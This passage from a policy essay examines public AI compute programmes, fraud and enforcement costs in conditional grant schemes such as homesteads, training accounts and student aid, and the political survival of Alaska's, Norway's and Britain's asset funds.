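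Keeping a fixed share of a growing total costs even more. If a data centre doubles in size and she pays for none of the expansion, her share falls from a millionth to half a millionth. AI companies are growing quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Promising her a constant share of the world's capacity therefore commits somebody else to keep buying machines on her behalf.

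### Public computing for researchers and firms

Nearly all public compute programmes offer quotas or cheap rentals, and most serve people with a research project or a company.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers, educators and students with computing, data and AI models, some of which come from more than 25 private partners. The US National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, says it has supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years. These figures don't show how many applicants failed to get access.

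In September 2026, NSF announced a centre to run the NAIRR, with $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, a national portal and user support, not for a large new stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, so $35 million would have covered less than eight hours of those costs. The NAIRR also has no permanent legal status, although senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to give it one, MeriTalk reports.

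California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud that the state has not yet built. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and train its users, preferably within the University of California. The project can't start until the legislature funds it, and the legislature had provided no money by spring 2026, according to California Compute, a coalition's website. The state had not appointed the consortium's members either, because the appointments also depended on funding. The consortium's plan is due on 1 January 2027, and in August the state's list of agency reports, Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed nothing filed.

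California's public universities and community colleges are discussing expanding their own alternatives to commercial AI while continuing to work with commercial providers, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026).

Other governments do more for companies. Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with about 5,400 advanced chips, gives free computing time mainly to researchers, with some for small firms. By late 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", support centres built around public supercomputers that startups and small firms can use free for research and innovation. India instead subsidises rentals from private providers. In 2025 about 38,000 chips were available to startups, researchers, students and public bodies there, at an average of roughly 65 rupees (75 US cents)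 an hour.

An insurance adjuster who had lost her job to AI would get little from these programmes unless she joined a research team, enrolled as a student or founded a company. Limiting access this way may be sensible, since chips are scarce and most households have no use for a supercomputer. But it means the programmes have hardly tested compute as a grant to the general public.

### Free AI for residents

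Malta comes closer with the free AI subscription it began offering in May 2026 to residents who complete a short education programme. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal as a way "to bring ChatGPT Plus to all citizens". People aged 14 and over take three courses, on the basics of AI, its everyday uses and its uses in learning, and then choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). They also need an electronic identity account (Quartz, 2026). At the US price of $20 a month, the ChatGPT Plus grant is worth about $240.

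About 15,800 people had earned a subscription by early July. By November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished were only about 6% of the country's population. Malaysia's version is smaller relative to its population. In July its prime minister offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

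South Korea plans to go much further. On 15 December 2026, it will launch a free public AI service with a chatbot that can help with taxes and official documents (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will provide it with no usage limits (Han, *Can AI be a public utility?*, 2026). The government is also supporting domestic industry by requiring that at least half of the service's models be Korean and that each operator give at least 30% of usage to Korean models from other companies. The programme runs through 2030 (Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026).

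The government is supplying up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year, and the operators have to make matching investments. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates how many people half of those chips could serve:

1. One chip produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model, so 256 chips produce 2.56 million.
2. A typical user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in each answer, or 2,000 tokens a day.
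3. Demand at the busiest time is six times the daily average.
4. On these assumptions, 256 chips can serve about 18.4 million people a day.

All 512 chips could therefore serve nearly 37 million people, more than the 23 million Koreans who already use generative AI. But some Korean models are about seven times as large as the one in this calculation, and a chip can serve far fewer people with those.

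The same numbers show how little computing a chatbot needs. At full capacity, 512 chips would produce about 8,500 tokens a day for each of South Korea's 52 million people, or 3.1 million a year. Altman's example of a trillion tokens each is over 300,000 times as much. If the chips cost $40,000 apiece, dividing ownership equally among Koreans would give each person an asset worth 39 cents. Pooled access can be useful to millions of people at that price because each person gets only a small amount of computing.

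AI agents need far more computing power than answering occasional questions does, because they work on a task for minutes or hours without waiting for another question. The government wants to give every citizen an agent, starting in 2027. An agent that produced 50 tokens a second around the clock would use as many tokens as 2,160 people asking four questions a day. The 512 chips could run about 102,000 such agents, enough for 0.2% of the population. South Korea would then have to buy many more chips, rely on smaller models or drop the promise of unlimited use. The government has said it will cover operating costs from 2027, but an official at an AI company told Nam that it was unclear how the service would pay for its tokens.

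### Whether access helps people start businesses

In his CSIS article, Girishankar argues for local compute pools on the grounds that "you cannot own what you cannot access". He sees growing evidence that workers with AI tools and training will pull ahead of those without them, and he hopes for millions of small and medium-sized firms that use AI. South Korean officials make a related argument when they compare access to AI with literacy and arithmetic, while OpenAI compares it with electricity.

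These are good arguments for a public service. Electricity made households much richer and let many of them run businesses from home, so a government might reasonably subsidise it. But a family with subsidised electricity doesn't own part of the power station, and its income doesn't rise when the power company's profits do.

The claim about businesses is also weaker for cheap AI than for expensive AI. Someone who can't afford a $20 subscription probably lacks most of the other things a new business needs, as many homesteaders did. A founder who wants to train a model or run hundreds of agents needs far more computing than a chatbot subscription provides. India's subsidised rentals would help her more, if she could pay the rest of the bill.

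The figures published so far don't show how much access helps. Malta's figures cover people who registered and finished a course, and the NAIRR's cover projects and research teams. Neither set measures whether anyone earned more, started a firm or would have done just as well without the grant. People who volunteer for a course on AI were probably more likely to use AI anyway, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the benefit. A programme with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and track both those selected and those turned down, as the Nigerian business competition did.

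### Selling, skill and control

Most recipients would probably sell their compute if they could, and not only because they needed cash. A voucher for a fixed amount of AI work would lose about 92% of its value in a year, so even a patient owner should use it or sell it quickly. The most likely buyers would be companies with better software and more customers than the recipients had. Recipients who sold would end up with money, which the government could have given them directly. Malta and South Korea avoid this by giving people a service instead of a tradable voucher.

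Equal access doesn't produce equal gains, because a programmer can get far more out of an AI agent than someone who has never used a chatbot. Without usage limits, the programmer also gets more computing power. South Korea's service is aimed mainly at people unfamiliar with AI, but Nam notes that free, unlimited use could attract heavy workloads from people who now pay. Malta's courses are meant to narrow the skill gap, and may do so for those who finish. About 18,000 of the 50,000 applicants had not finished by November, though some were presumably still working on it. Requiring the course also denies a subscription to the people who struggle most with it.

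The most important difference from ownership is that the supplier keeps control. A Maltese subscriber has no right to a second year, and she can't stop the company from changing the product during the first. The government has refused to publish its contract with OpenAI, citing commercial sensitivity, and offered only a confidential reading to the opposition member who had asked for it. At the US price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost $7.7 million a year, but the price Malta pays is not public. A state-owned cloud such as CalCompute would reduce dependence on private suppliers, but its users would depend on the state.

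Hardware at home is the exception. In 2025 the best freely downloadable models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A family that owned such a chip could go on using last year's AI even if every subscription and public programme ended. But the chip would sit idle much of the time, and the family could hardly live on income from it, because anyone else with the same chip could offer the same service.

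## How conditions are gamed, and what enforcement costs

A family can do what it likes with a chip it bought itself. When a government attaches a use condition to a grant, somebody has to check whether recipients comply, and some will find it cheaper to pretend. For a person who thinks only about money, cheating pays when

B > C + p × F

Suppose the grant is worth $10,000 (B), faking compliance costs $500 (C), and the penalty is $20,000 (F). A cheat gains $9,500 before any penalty, so cheating loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught (p) is above 47.5%. If the government also takes back the grant from everyone it catches, that threshold falls to about 32%.

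Few agencies catch even a third of cheats, and a higher penalty helps only if they can pay it. A recipient who has spent the grant and has only $2,000 can lose no more than that, so a fine wouldn't deter her even if inspectors caught everyone.

Stricter checks also hurt honest people. If 500 of 10,000 applicants are cheats, a check that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants stops 450 cheats and 475 honest people. A stricter version might catch 95% of the cheats but flag 15% of the honest applicants, because someone who has moved often and has no passport can look like a cheat. It would stop 25 more cheats and 950 more honest people. The forms would also deter other honest people from applying.

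Checking applicants can cost more than it saves. If 5% of $1,000 grants go to cheats, the average loss is $50 a grant. A check that caught every cheat would still lose money if it cost more than $50 per applicant, unless it also deterred many cheats from applying.

### Homestead claims

The government had few inspectors to check the oaths and witness statements with which homesteaders proved their five years on the land, so ranchers paid other people to file claims. Paul Gates's *History of Public Land Law Development* cites an investigator in Nebraska who reported in about 1902 that cattlemen had hired "thousands upon thousands" of drifters and railway workers to claim land along their illegal fences. If the government suspended the claims, the cattlemen could keep the fences up through years of appeals. Bogus settlers also claimed part of a rancher's range so that he would buy them out.

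Other claimants put up a flimsy shack and left. In one popular story, claimants swore they had built a "12 by 14" house without saying that the measurements were in inches.

The simplest method was to buy the land early, which by 1903 took 14 months' residence, and then resell it. In Minnesota, Gates reports, 89% of the claims bought this way in the timber belt were transferred, mostly on the day of payment or soon after. The figure was 96% in the mineral belt and 36% in farming country. Filers in the timber and mineral belts included waitresses, clerks and schoolteachers, and most of the profit went to whoever had organised them.

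Many early buyers were real farmers, though. Some borrowed $200 to buy their claim so they could mortgage it for $500 to $1,000 or more and improve the farm. Others had failed and wanted to salvage something. In 1912 Congress cut the residence period to three years and let settlers spend five months of each year elsewhere, and early purchases fell sharply. Some of the apparent evasion was therefore a response to a residence rule that was too strict.

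Historians disagree about how common homestead fraud was. In 1885 William Sparks, the head of the General Land Office, put it at 40% of homestead claims, and estimates for the settlement laws as a whole ran from 50% to 95%. Fred Shannon's figures imply 22% to 37%. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo examined the records of all 621 successful claims in ten Nebraska townships and concluded that no more than 8.5% were fraudulent. They call half that rate plausible in the extracts reproduced by Far Outliers.

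Their method is much better than an official's guess, but the numbers measure different things. Sparks counted claims filed, including many that never led to title, while the three historians counted only titles granted and chose townships where homesteaders had taken most of the land. A study of Minnesota's timber belt would surely have found more fraud. Fraud was probably uncommon on ordinary farmland and very common wherever timber, minerals or water made a claim valuable to someone who didn't want to farm.

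Neighbours may explain the low fraud rate on farmland. According to another extract from the book, in Far Outliers' *Missouri River Travelogue*, people living nearby knew the ground, often wanted it for their own children, and noticed when nobody was farming it. The historian Paula Nelson notes in a review that the same respected early settlers testified for one homesteader after another. That could have made fraud easier if a witness was corrupt, but a local witness at least knew whether the farm existed.

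Sparks made the opposite error. In April 1885, a month after taking office, he suspended claims across much of the West, including honest ones. Land and mortgage brokers organised a letter-writing campaign about the hardship to settlers, and the government revoked the order within about a year. Gates thinks a genuine settler who was in no hurry for title would not have suffered, but one who needed a mortgage to buy a plough would have.

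Enforcement could pay for itself. In 1902 the land office collected $284,078 from fines, settlements and seized timber, nearly $100,000 more than its investigators cost. But it cancelled only 921 claims that year and had 5,468 cases pending.

### Britain's learning accounts

In September 2000 the British government launched Individual Learning Accounts in England. Each account recorded discounts on training but held no savings. For example, the government would put £150 towards a first course if the learner paid at least £25. The government paid the training company when the company reported that the learner had started.

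Officials worried mainly that too few people would sign up, so they kept the rules light. *Individual Learning Accounts* (2002), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that some local pilots had checked learners' National Insurance numbers and looked for inflated prices. But the national scheme didn't vet the quality of training companies or check that account holders were genuine. Nearly 9,000 companies registered, and thirteen of them each signed up more than 10,000 people without anyone in the department noticing.

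Some companies opened accounts for people without their knowledge. In one survey, more than a quarter of the learners recorded as having started had done no training, though two fifths of those said they were waiting for a course to begin. The rule that learners must contribute didn't help much, since 16% said they had paid nothing.

On 23 November 2001 the government closed the scheme on police advice, after allegations that somebody was offering large numbers of account details for sale. It had spent £273.4 million on it, against a budget of £199 million. The National Audit Office later reported an estimate of £97 million in fraudulent and irregular payments, more than a third of that spending. But *‘Fraud’ is traced to confusion* (Hook, 2002) reports that some people who found their accounts empty had spent the money themselves by mistake.

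The closure also froze about £15 million in payments and left some training companies very short of cash. By June 2002 the government had paid 95% of claims, so most of the companies it had kept waiting were apparently owed the money.

### France's training accounts

France made a similar bet in 2018, when it let workers buy courses directly through an app with money from a personal training account. The scheme costs about €2 billion a year. The French Senate's *La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)* (2026) puts fraud at between €43 million and €250 million a year and describes three main kinds:

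- A worker and a training company agree to bill for a fake course, and the company gives the worker some of the money or a gift card.
- Thieves steal a worker's login details, or pose as a legitimate training company.
- A company provides real training that doesn't qualify for public money, or charges far more than it costs.

The first kind is the hardest to detect because neither side has a reason to complain. In one large case, investigators arrested nine people in January 2025 over suspected fraud of more than €15 million, according to ONAF (2026), the national anti-fraud office. France compétences' *Le compte personnel de formation* (2026) gives the average price of a course as €1,647, so that sum would have paid for about 9,000 courses.

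France kept its scheme and added controls. Workers now log in through a secure national identity service, companies need a quality certificate, and the state bank that runs the accounts can suspend payments when it has serious doubts. The number of companies listed on the scheme fell from over 20,000 in early 2022 to about 14,000. Officials say the bank's controls protected nearly €104 million in 2025, but the public gained less than that because many of the fraudsters have moved on to apprenticeship subsidies.

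To save money and discourage frivolous courses, France also introduced a €100 charge, from which jobseekers are exempt, and capped what people can spend on some kinds of training. These measures save much more than the fraud controls, but they affect honest people. The charge seems to have slightly reduced use by workers below managerial level, and the caps may favour cheap, low-quality courses. Companies might also split one course into several to get around the caps.

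### Fake students

American student aid has a spending condition and, in practice, a behaviour condition, since students have to enrol and take part in classes. Thieves satisfy both by creating "ghost students", applying for aid in a stolen name, enrolling at a college that teaches online, and collecting whatever is left after tuition. Some fake students hand in homework to stay enrolled until the money arrives, according to Fortune (2025). Professors sometimes find that almost none of the students in a class are real, while real students can't get into courses they need to graduate.

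*Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that the FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts and more than $130 million in stolen money. That is only about $157 an account, so most of them must have produced nothing. In California, 31.4% of applications to community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent, but the thieves got only about $13 million. *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* (ABC7 News) gives a higher national figure from the Department of Education, more than $350 million over five years.

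The government began requiring proof of identity from many first-time applicants in June 2025. Within a week it had flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities, and by December it had prevented $1 billion in fraud that year, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2025). That total is hard to interpret because an applicant who never comes back with an identity card might be a thief or an 18-year-old who doesn't have one.

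Since April 2026, software has assessed every applicant as they fill in the form, and only those it flags as risky have to show government identification. This spares most honest students but leaves the burden on people with unusual records.

### Misused computing power

Compute is easy to misuse because a chip does the same work whoever benefits. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used about $150,000 of university supercomputer time to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000, or about six cents for every dollar of computing. Giving people compute instead of cash therefore makes cheating less profitable, but a cheater can waste far more than they gain.

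Companies that give away computing time have also had trouble with misuse. In 2021 the software company GitLab began requiring new free users to provide a payment card before they could use its shared machines, because people were mining cryptocurrency on them. The requirement deters someone who wants to open a thousand accounts, but it also excludes honest people who don't have a card.

Mining at least puts an unusual load on a machine, so operators can look for it. Resale is harder to detect. Suppose a government rents chips to small firms for $0.75 an hour when the market price is $2. A firm that resells its hours to a stranger for $1.75 makes a dollar an hour without doing any work. If the firm runs the stranger's program itself and sends back the results, it looks like a business serving a customer, and it may be one. A rule against resale would need to define the difference between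 reselling chip time and serving a customer.

### Higher prices and relabelled spending

Grants can miss their purpose even when everybody obeys the law. When people can spend a grant only on certain products, the sellers of those products can often raise their prices. How much of the grant they capture depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price:

sellers' share = demand response ÷ (demand response + supply response)

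Suppose every home buyer in a city gets a $10,000 grant, and a 1% change in price changes the quantity demanded by 1% and the quantity supplied by 0.5%. Sellers capture two thirds of the grant, because prices rise by about $6,700, and buyers are about $3,300 better off. If builders could respond ten times as strongly to price, sellers would capture a sixth. When only a few buyers have grants, prices rise much less, but buyers without grants pay the higher price too.

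Sellers can also charge more when buyers have no reason to look for lower prices. A French worker with €1,600 that she can use only for training currently gains little by choosing an €800 course. The Senate report finds that language courses cost an average of €176.50 an hour, 16 times the hourly average for courses leading to registered vocational qualifications. Part of the gap may reflect private lessons, which cost more per student than classes. A flat €100 charge doesn't encourage learners to choose a cheaper course, since they pay the same for either. A charge proportional to the price would, and the report suggests considering one.

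Families can also get around the conditions by using the grant for spending they had already planned. If parents have saved $11,000 for their daughter's degree and she gets an $11,000 baby bond, the bond can pay for the degree and the parents can spend their savings on a car. The grant has then in effect paid for the car, even though every receipt is genuine.

Britain's learning accounts must have subsidised a good deal of training that people would have bought anyway. In three surveys, only 38% to 50% of users said they could not have paid for their course without the account, though not everyone who could have paid would have done so. About a quarter of users were graduates. In pilots that recruited through community groups, three quarters of users said they could not otherwise have paid, but the pilots attracted only 3,279 people against a target of 11,100.

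Even with relabelling, the family has $11,000 more than before, so the grant still works for a government that only wants to spread wealth. But the government could have given the family cash and saved the cost of checking receipts.

### What each design has to verify

The cost of enforcement depends mostly on what officials need to know.

| What officials verify | Example | When they check | Common ways to cheat |
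|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | A locked account for every child | At opening and at payout | Stolen identities, claims for dead people |
| A purchase | A training account | At each purchase | Fake courses, kickbacks, inflated prices |
| Years of real use | A homestead, or compute for running a business | Throughout | Hired claimants, sham activity, false witnesses |

Identity is the cheapest condition to verify, because the government already has birth, death and tax records. A holding condition adds little to the cost, since the bank or fund that keeps the shares refuses to sell them and nobody has to watch the owner.

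Purchases are harder to verify, but the government can focus on checking sellers. France pays for about 1.4 million training courses a year from about 14,000 listed companies, so inspectors have roughly one company to monitor per hundred courses. This is risky because sellers often gain more from fraud than buyers do, as in Britain, where the government relied on training companies to report whether their own customers had attended.

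Real use is the most expensive condition to verify. Under the Homestead Act, checking farmland was fairly cheap because anybody could see whether a field had wheat in it, and the neighbours had a reason to look. If a woman gets compute to start a translation business, her neighbours can't see whether she uses it. Officials would have to check her files and customers, probably at an absurd cost for a grant worth a few hundred dollars.

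### Cheaper faking and cheaper checking

AI changes the calculation at the start of this section mainly by making faking cheaper. Suppose a fake student brings in $3,000 and the thief is abroad, where the police can't reach him. If he pays someone $400 to do each fake student's coursework, he needs to succeed more than 13% of the time to make a profit. If a chatbot does it for $5, he breaks even with one success in 600. A college that cut the success rate from 20% to 5% would make the first operation unprofitable but leave the second highly profitable.

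Checking has also become cheaper. Software can screen every application, where staff could examine only a sample. It works best against large operations, because a gang that invents thousands of fake students tends to repeat the same patterns. Unusual patterns in aid data led prosecutors to charge five people this autumn and seize more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency, according to TechSpot. California's community colleges use an AI system to find fake students before they register.

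None of this helps much against a real person who fakes her own use of a grant. Her identity is genuine and she has only one account, so there is no pattern to find. An AI agent can write her a business plan, a website and a year of invoices in an afternoon. Officials would do better to rely on records that are costly to fake, such as tax payments or money from customers who have tax records of their own. But an honest founder whose business hadn't yet sold anything would fail this test too.

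Under full automation, real use would be hard even to define. A recipient could tell an agent to run a business with her compute and never think about it again. The business would have real customers and pay taxes, even though she did no work. To enforce a rule that she do the work herself, the government would have to watch her instead of the business.

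## Which promises governments keep: accounts, dividends and their political survival

Recipients can break the terms of a grant, and so can the government that made it. Supporters of universal basic capital (UBC) think an asset people own in their own name is harder to take away than a yearly payment. Alaska's dividend, Norway's oil fund and Britain's Child Trust Fund have all run for more than twenty years, long enough to see which promises politicians broke.

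### How Alaska's dividend works

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put a quarter of the state's royalties from oil, gas and mining into a Permanent Fund. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund began with a deposit of $734,000 in February 1977 and was worth $91.9 billion by June 2026, which is about $124,000 for every Alaskan.

The fund has two parts. The constitution protects the principal, so politicians can invest it but can't spend it. The investment earnings go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary majority vote. Dividends come out of the reserve.

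The legislature first planned to pay people $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers, so the first dividend was an equal $1,000. State law then set the amount by a formula:

dividend = 21% × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ 2 ÷ (number of eligible residents)

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, for example, 21% of the five-year total would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, divided among 600,000 people, would give each person $3,500. Net income includes gains only on investments the fund has sold, and adding up five years keeps one bad year from eliminating the dividend.

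### How the dividend shrank

For more than thirty years the state paid what the formula required. The dividend was very popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

But Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, and it relied on oil for most of its budget. When oil prices collapsed after 2014, the state ran deficits of billions of dollars a year. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

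Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the fund to pay the full formula amount automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the royalties that go into the fund, but not for a dividend paid out of its earnings. So the formula is still in the statute but isn't binding. The legislature has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it like any other spending.

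A year later the legislature began using the fund to pay for government. It now draws 5% of the fund's average value each year. Alaska News reports that the draw was $3.8 billion in the year to June 2026, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, and paid for both dividends and public services.

That is about $6,300 for each person who receives a dividend. In October 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due $1,000 each, plus a $200 "energy relief" payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then. The fund was worth about $53 billion in 2016 and has grown since.

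Voters have objected to the cuts. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost, but the legislature never approved the back payments. Alaskans want large dividends, but they also want the state to fund schools without an income tax, and since 2016 it has usually done so by paying smaller dividends.

For households, a lower dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. A cut of $2,000 per person takes 20% of the income of a family of four with $40,000, and 2% of the income of one with $400,000. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that the cuts hurt middle- and lower-income families because they have little other income from capital. Nationally, the richest fifth of households averaged about $10,200 from interest, dividends, rent and similar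 sources in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. An income tax would have taken more from the rich, and would also have collected some money from the many oil workers who live in other states.

### The dividend's effects on work and poverty

The dividend's record on jobs gave politicians no reason to cut it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied its effect in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Every Alaskan gets the dividend, so they had no comparison group within the state. Instead, they compared Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had closely tracked its employment before 1982.

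Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job. The share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken part-time jobs they would not otherwise have had. They think the dividend also created work, because Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation.

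A comparison based on one state can miss small effects, and a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too little to live on. The study is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't make people stop working, but weak evidence about a payment large enough to replace wages.

The dividend also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the federal poverty line, or 2% to 3% of the population. Another study from the university that year predicted that a $1,000 cut would push 12,000 to 15,000 people below the line, so the legislature had a fair idea of who would suffer most.

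### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway has far more oil money per person than Alaska but pays its citizens no dividend. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad, and each year transfers some of the money to the national budget. The fund holds $2.1 trillion and pays for about a fifth of public spending, ImpactAlpha reports. Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools and lower taxes than they would otherwise pay. Trammell and Ho class this as closer to "universal basic services" than to a basic income.

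Since 2001 a guideline has limited spending from Norway's fund to its expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Three percent of the fund's $2.1 trillion is $63 billion, or about $11,000 per Norwegian. The guideline lets governments spend more in a recession, as they did during the pandemic. It is a political agreement that parliament could abandon at any time, with less legal force than the protection for the principal of Alaska's fund, but no government has abandoned it.

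One likely reason is that Norway kept its taxes. The fund supplies a fifth of the budget, so a bad year in the markets is manageable and politicians have less need to raid it. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful, and had little other revenue when oil prices fell. Norway's main parties also agreed on the fund before it was large, and investing abroad keeps its money away from Norwegian companies and regions that would lobby for it.

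Governments have also been lucky that the fund has grown so much, because they could follow the rule and still spend more almost every year. A long fall in share prices would test the rule much harder.

Paying no dividend probably helps the fund survive, because people can't campaign for a bigger payment when there isn't one. But it also leaves individuals with no claim. If a Norwegian government closed a hospital and cut taxes on the rich instead, nobody could point to a payment they had lost.

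### Britain's Child Trust Fund

Britain's Child Trust Fund, which opened in 2005, gave each eligible child personal title to an investment or savings account. The government put in about £250, or £500 if the family was poor. The scheme covered children born from 1 September 2002 to 2 January 2011. Nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18, and then the child could spend it on anything.

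Parents received a voucher and chose a provider. If they did nothing for a year, the tax authority opened an account for them, as it did for 28% of children, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). The government paid about £2 billion into 6.3 million accounts in total. From September 2009 it also made a second payment of £250 or £500 when a child turned seven.

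In May 2010, less than two weeks after taking office, the new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats announced the end of the scheme. That August it stopped the payments made at age seven and cut the deposit for newborns to £50 or £100. It paid nothing for babies born after 2 January 2011. In *Speech by the Chief Secretary to the Treasury*, Laws (2010) put the saving at £320 million in the first year and £520 million in the next.

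Laws called it "a deception" to say that the scheme made young people richer, because, he argued, the government was borrowing money that they would have to repay. This is partly right, since borrowing £250 to give a child £250 creates no wealth unless the investment earns more than the loan costs. But the argument leaves out redistribution. Suppose a poor child gets £500, a richer one gets £250, and each later repays £375 in tax. The poor child is £125 better off, and would gain more if richer adults paid a larger share of the tax.

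The decision caused little protest. Ben-Galim (2011) interviewed people who had worked on the policy to find out why. She wrote the study, *Asset stripping*, for a think tank that had itself proposed a British baby bond in 2000. She concluded that the scheme had never had much support outside a small group of ministers, advisers and academics, and that its closure seemed to have no direct losers. Most of the babies who would miss out had not been born, and their parents had not yet received anything.

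The scheme's supporters also lacked clear results to defend it with. In 2009–10 families added money to only 22% of accounts, although an early evaluation had predicted that 70% of parents would contribute. A later evaluation, based on interviews with about 2,500 parents, found no significant effect on total savings for children as a whole. It did find about £600 more in savings for children whose families didn't own a home, the group that most needed the help. By the time the government published these findings in January 2011, it had closed the scheme to newborns.

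### What happened to the accounts

No later government has taken back the accounts that children already had. Families, friends and others had put about £5.7 billion into them by 2021, £3.8 billion of it after the government's payments ended.

But legal ownership protected only the money already in the accounts. Only one year's group of children received the payment at age seven, and millions of others with accounts never did. The tax authority also gave the scheme less attention, publishing no annual statistics between 2013 and 2021 and not pursuing every provider that failed to report. Providers no longer had to send yearly statements for accounts that nobody was paying into. They could still charge up to 1.5% a year on the standard account. At that rate, charges over 18 years take about 24% of what a deposit would otherwise be worth.

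The oldest children turned 18 in September 2020. *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026) reports official figures showing that about 3,784,000 accounts had matured by April 2026, of which 827,000, or 22%, were still unclaimed. These held £2,310 on average, or about £1.9 billion in total. The unclaimed share was 25% a year earlier, based on figures in HMRC's *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025). Although the share is falling, the number of unclaimed accounts has risen because more accounts mature every month, and will until 2029.

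Some of these owners may have chosen to leave the money invested, but many have probably forgotten the account or never knew about it. The unclaimed accounts are smaller than average, and just over half of those the tax authority opened itself belonged to children in low-income families. In June 2026 the government set up a taskforce with providers to trace the owners (HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026)). The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, has seen customers pay private firms £400 to find an account they could have traced for free.

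Owning an account is also of little use to someone who can't legally manage it. An estimated 63,000 to 126,000 account holders will lack the mental capacity to manage their money at 18, and their parents generally have to ask a court for access. The National Audit Office reports that some families found the court process slow and costly, though some providers now release up to £5,000 without a court order.

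It is less clear how the others used their money, because the official figures group people who spent it with people whose provider moved it into an adult savings account. The provider Healthy Investment reported that the "overwhelming majority" of its first customers to turn 18 kept their money invested. In a similar scheme without government deposits, only 6.5% of young people emptied their accounts within a year, according to Bank of Scotland's *18-year-olds ‘aren’t plundering’ Junior ISAs, AJ Bell finds*. Both findings come from companies that want families to keep saving, and the second covers only children whose parents had chosen to open an account and pay into it. The findings make it seem unlikely that most young people spend the money as soon as they turn 18, but they don't show what those from poor families did.

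### What politicians left alone

The three schemes lost different things.

| Scheme | What lasted | What politicians cut | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | The fund | The yearly dividend | Every resident, and the poor most relative to income |
| Norway | The fund and its spending rule | The limit on spending, from 4% to 3% | Nobody in particular |
| Britain | Accounts that children already had | New accounts and most payments at age seven | Children, most of them not yet born |

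In Alaska and Britain, politicians left alone the assets already set aside and cut future payments. This supports the case for personal title, but only for money the government has already handed over. A large stake given at birth would be fairly safe, but yearly top-ups would be about as exposed to cuts as Alaska's dividends. The federal deposits into Trump Accounts could end even more quietly than Britain's did, because they cover only children born up to 2028 and will lapse unless Congress extends them.

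Governments have also taken personal accounts. In late 2010 Hungary told about 3 million people with compulsory private pension accounts to move the money to the state or give up the state pension they would earn from future work. Nearly all of them moved it. The Hungarian accounts held far more money than the British children's, around a tenth of the country's annual output, and the government badly needed it. British ministers may have left the Child Trust Fund accounts alone partly because those accounts held so little. Universal basic capital on a scale that could replace wages would tempt governments much more.

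### Voters without wages

In all three countries, most adults work or expect to, and employers need them. Trammell and Ho describe the fear that people in an automated economy would lose this leverage, and then their payments.

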